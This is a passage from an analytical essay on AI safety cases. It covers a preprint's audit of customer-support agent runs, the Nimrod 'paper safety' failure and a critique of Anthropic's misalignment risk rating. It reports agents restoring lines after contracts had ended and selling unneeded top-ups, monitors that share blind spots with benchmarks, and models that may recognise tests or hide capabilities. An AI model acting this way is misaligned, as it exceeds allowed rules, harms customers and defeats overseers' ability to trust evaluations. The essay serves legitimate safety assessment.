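| Gate | Would this call restore a line after a record of an ended contract? | 30 | 407 | Required actions that the agent leaves out |

In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had plenty of data left, said so, and then sold a top-up. The sale broke none of the listed rules, but the support check flagged it because only running out of data would have justified a top-up.

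The monitor and the benchmark flagged 161 of the same runs, whereas independent methods with the same flag rates would have shared about 93. Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's scores, so their agreement is not confirmation. The preprint's rule is that sources with shared labels are "one witness, not two". Because of this training, the monitor also missed a kind of breach that the benchmark misses. In 30 runs, agents restored a line after reading that its contract had ended, and the monitor detected none of those breaches.

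The gate refused all 30 calls when they were replayed through it. In a system with the gate, the prohibition holds without exception, provided that every call goes through the gate and the gate has the history it needs. The system without the gate still doesn't meet the prohibition, so a developer can't cite the gate's guarantee for agents that run without one.

Evidence about the agent without the gate doesn't carry over to the gated system either. The agent without the gate never broke seven of the rules, which establishes them for these 456 runs. But once a gate refuses a call, the agent has to do something else, such as apologise, try another tool or mislead the customer. The recordings can't show which it would do, because nothing in them refused the call. The ledger therefore has no evidence about the other 19 rules for the gated system.

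The obligations still unaddressed for both systems include the probability of breaking any listed rule in real use, whether a contract had actually ended (the log shows only what was in the records), and every rule that nobody listed. The 49 runs that no method flagged are not evidence of compliance. Not all 407 flagged runs are proven failures, because Huang let the monitor raise false alarms on up to 10 per cent of runs that the benchmark passed.

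The preprint uses simple stand-ins for the published methods, several of which Huang co-wrote, and tests them on one collection of runs, so the counts may well differ on other collections. The rule against transferring evidence between deployments doesn't depend on those counts.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ in an independent role, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet it "missed the key dangers", according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

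The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They showed confirmation bias by looking for a way to document a conclusion they already held. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", with obscure language, audits that checked only process, and documents that sat on shelves.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", but the Ministry of Defence rejected the change, according to Feakins and colleagues.

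Feakins and colleagues see a danger of paper safety in AI. They say most published safety cases for advanced models are made after the model exists and argue that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. The example safety case they give, written in GSN, follows two hazards through development, release and use: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Its top goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Covering two hazards isn't enough to support a goal that broad, so a full case would also need a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete.

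Other critics object to the whole approach. Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout a system's life, and that evaluation continues after release. This is a good defence of the method, but it gives less reason to think that a company eager to release a model will follow the method properly. The Nimrod safety case was done badly even though the people writing it had four years.

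The proposed remedy for bias is to give somebody the job of attacking the argument. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Bloomfield and Rushby's approach does this with counter-claims and whole counter-cases. Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, in which the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. But a critic needs access to the evidence, and METR could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems itself. QinetiQ's independent role also did not prevent the Nimrod safety case from failing.

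Few practitioners defend methods that assign a number to confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues report that of 19 people interviewed about safety cases, one viewed these methods favourably and 13 unfavourably. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway that found that the methods' inventors usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that they assign numbers only to arguments already judged sound, and that no single measurement can express confidence.

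*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that counts doubts instead of using probabilities. A score of 7|8 means that a team has resolved seven of the eight doubts it found, not that it has 87.5 per cent confidence. The weakness of this method is that a team could score 3|3 by looking for only three doubts.

### Anthropic's misalignment rating

A developer's risk rating is in effect the top claim of a safety case. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) argued by comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated as very low. It reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. A critique on LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, finds a similar weakness in that older model's card, arguing that some of its reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons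 or tests that the card's own findings put in doubt.

Six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. This is the right response to a defeater, because Anthropic needed only grounds to think that its evidence no longer supported the old rating, not proof that the rating was wrong.

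Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, keeps the rating at "low" and refers to an August report for the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides that argument into eight claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Its four supports have weaker wording:

| Basis | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
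| Experience with deliberately adversarial training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes of the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of those models | Unlikely |

Four moderate reasons can together make a strong case, but only to the extent that they could fail separately. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones both seem to depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment. If models behave well in tests because they recognise them, both could be wrong at once. Such an error would matter a great deal, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed.

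Anthropic lists four limitations. Models may recognise tests more often, or have stronger hidden capabilities, than Anthropic believes. Relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. In Assurance 2.0's terms, these look like residual doubts that Anthropic has accepted. The report also contains Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors in the reasoning but is hardly independent evidence about Claude.

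Applying the August argument to Opus 5.5 also requires a side-claim that nothing relevant differs in the model released in September. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, though it adds that the company's alignment testing "still has limits". The card also reports that, without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but this result bears mainly on a different claim, about misuse by people.

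The announcement names METR and a firm called Frontier Design as outside testers. But the card's summary cites external findings to support its conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research, and METR's evaluation did not cover alignment properties. It would therefore be an overclaim to say that outside testers confirmed that the misalignment risk is low. The published evidence supports saying that Anthropic judges the risk to be low and lists four ways that judgement could be wrong.
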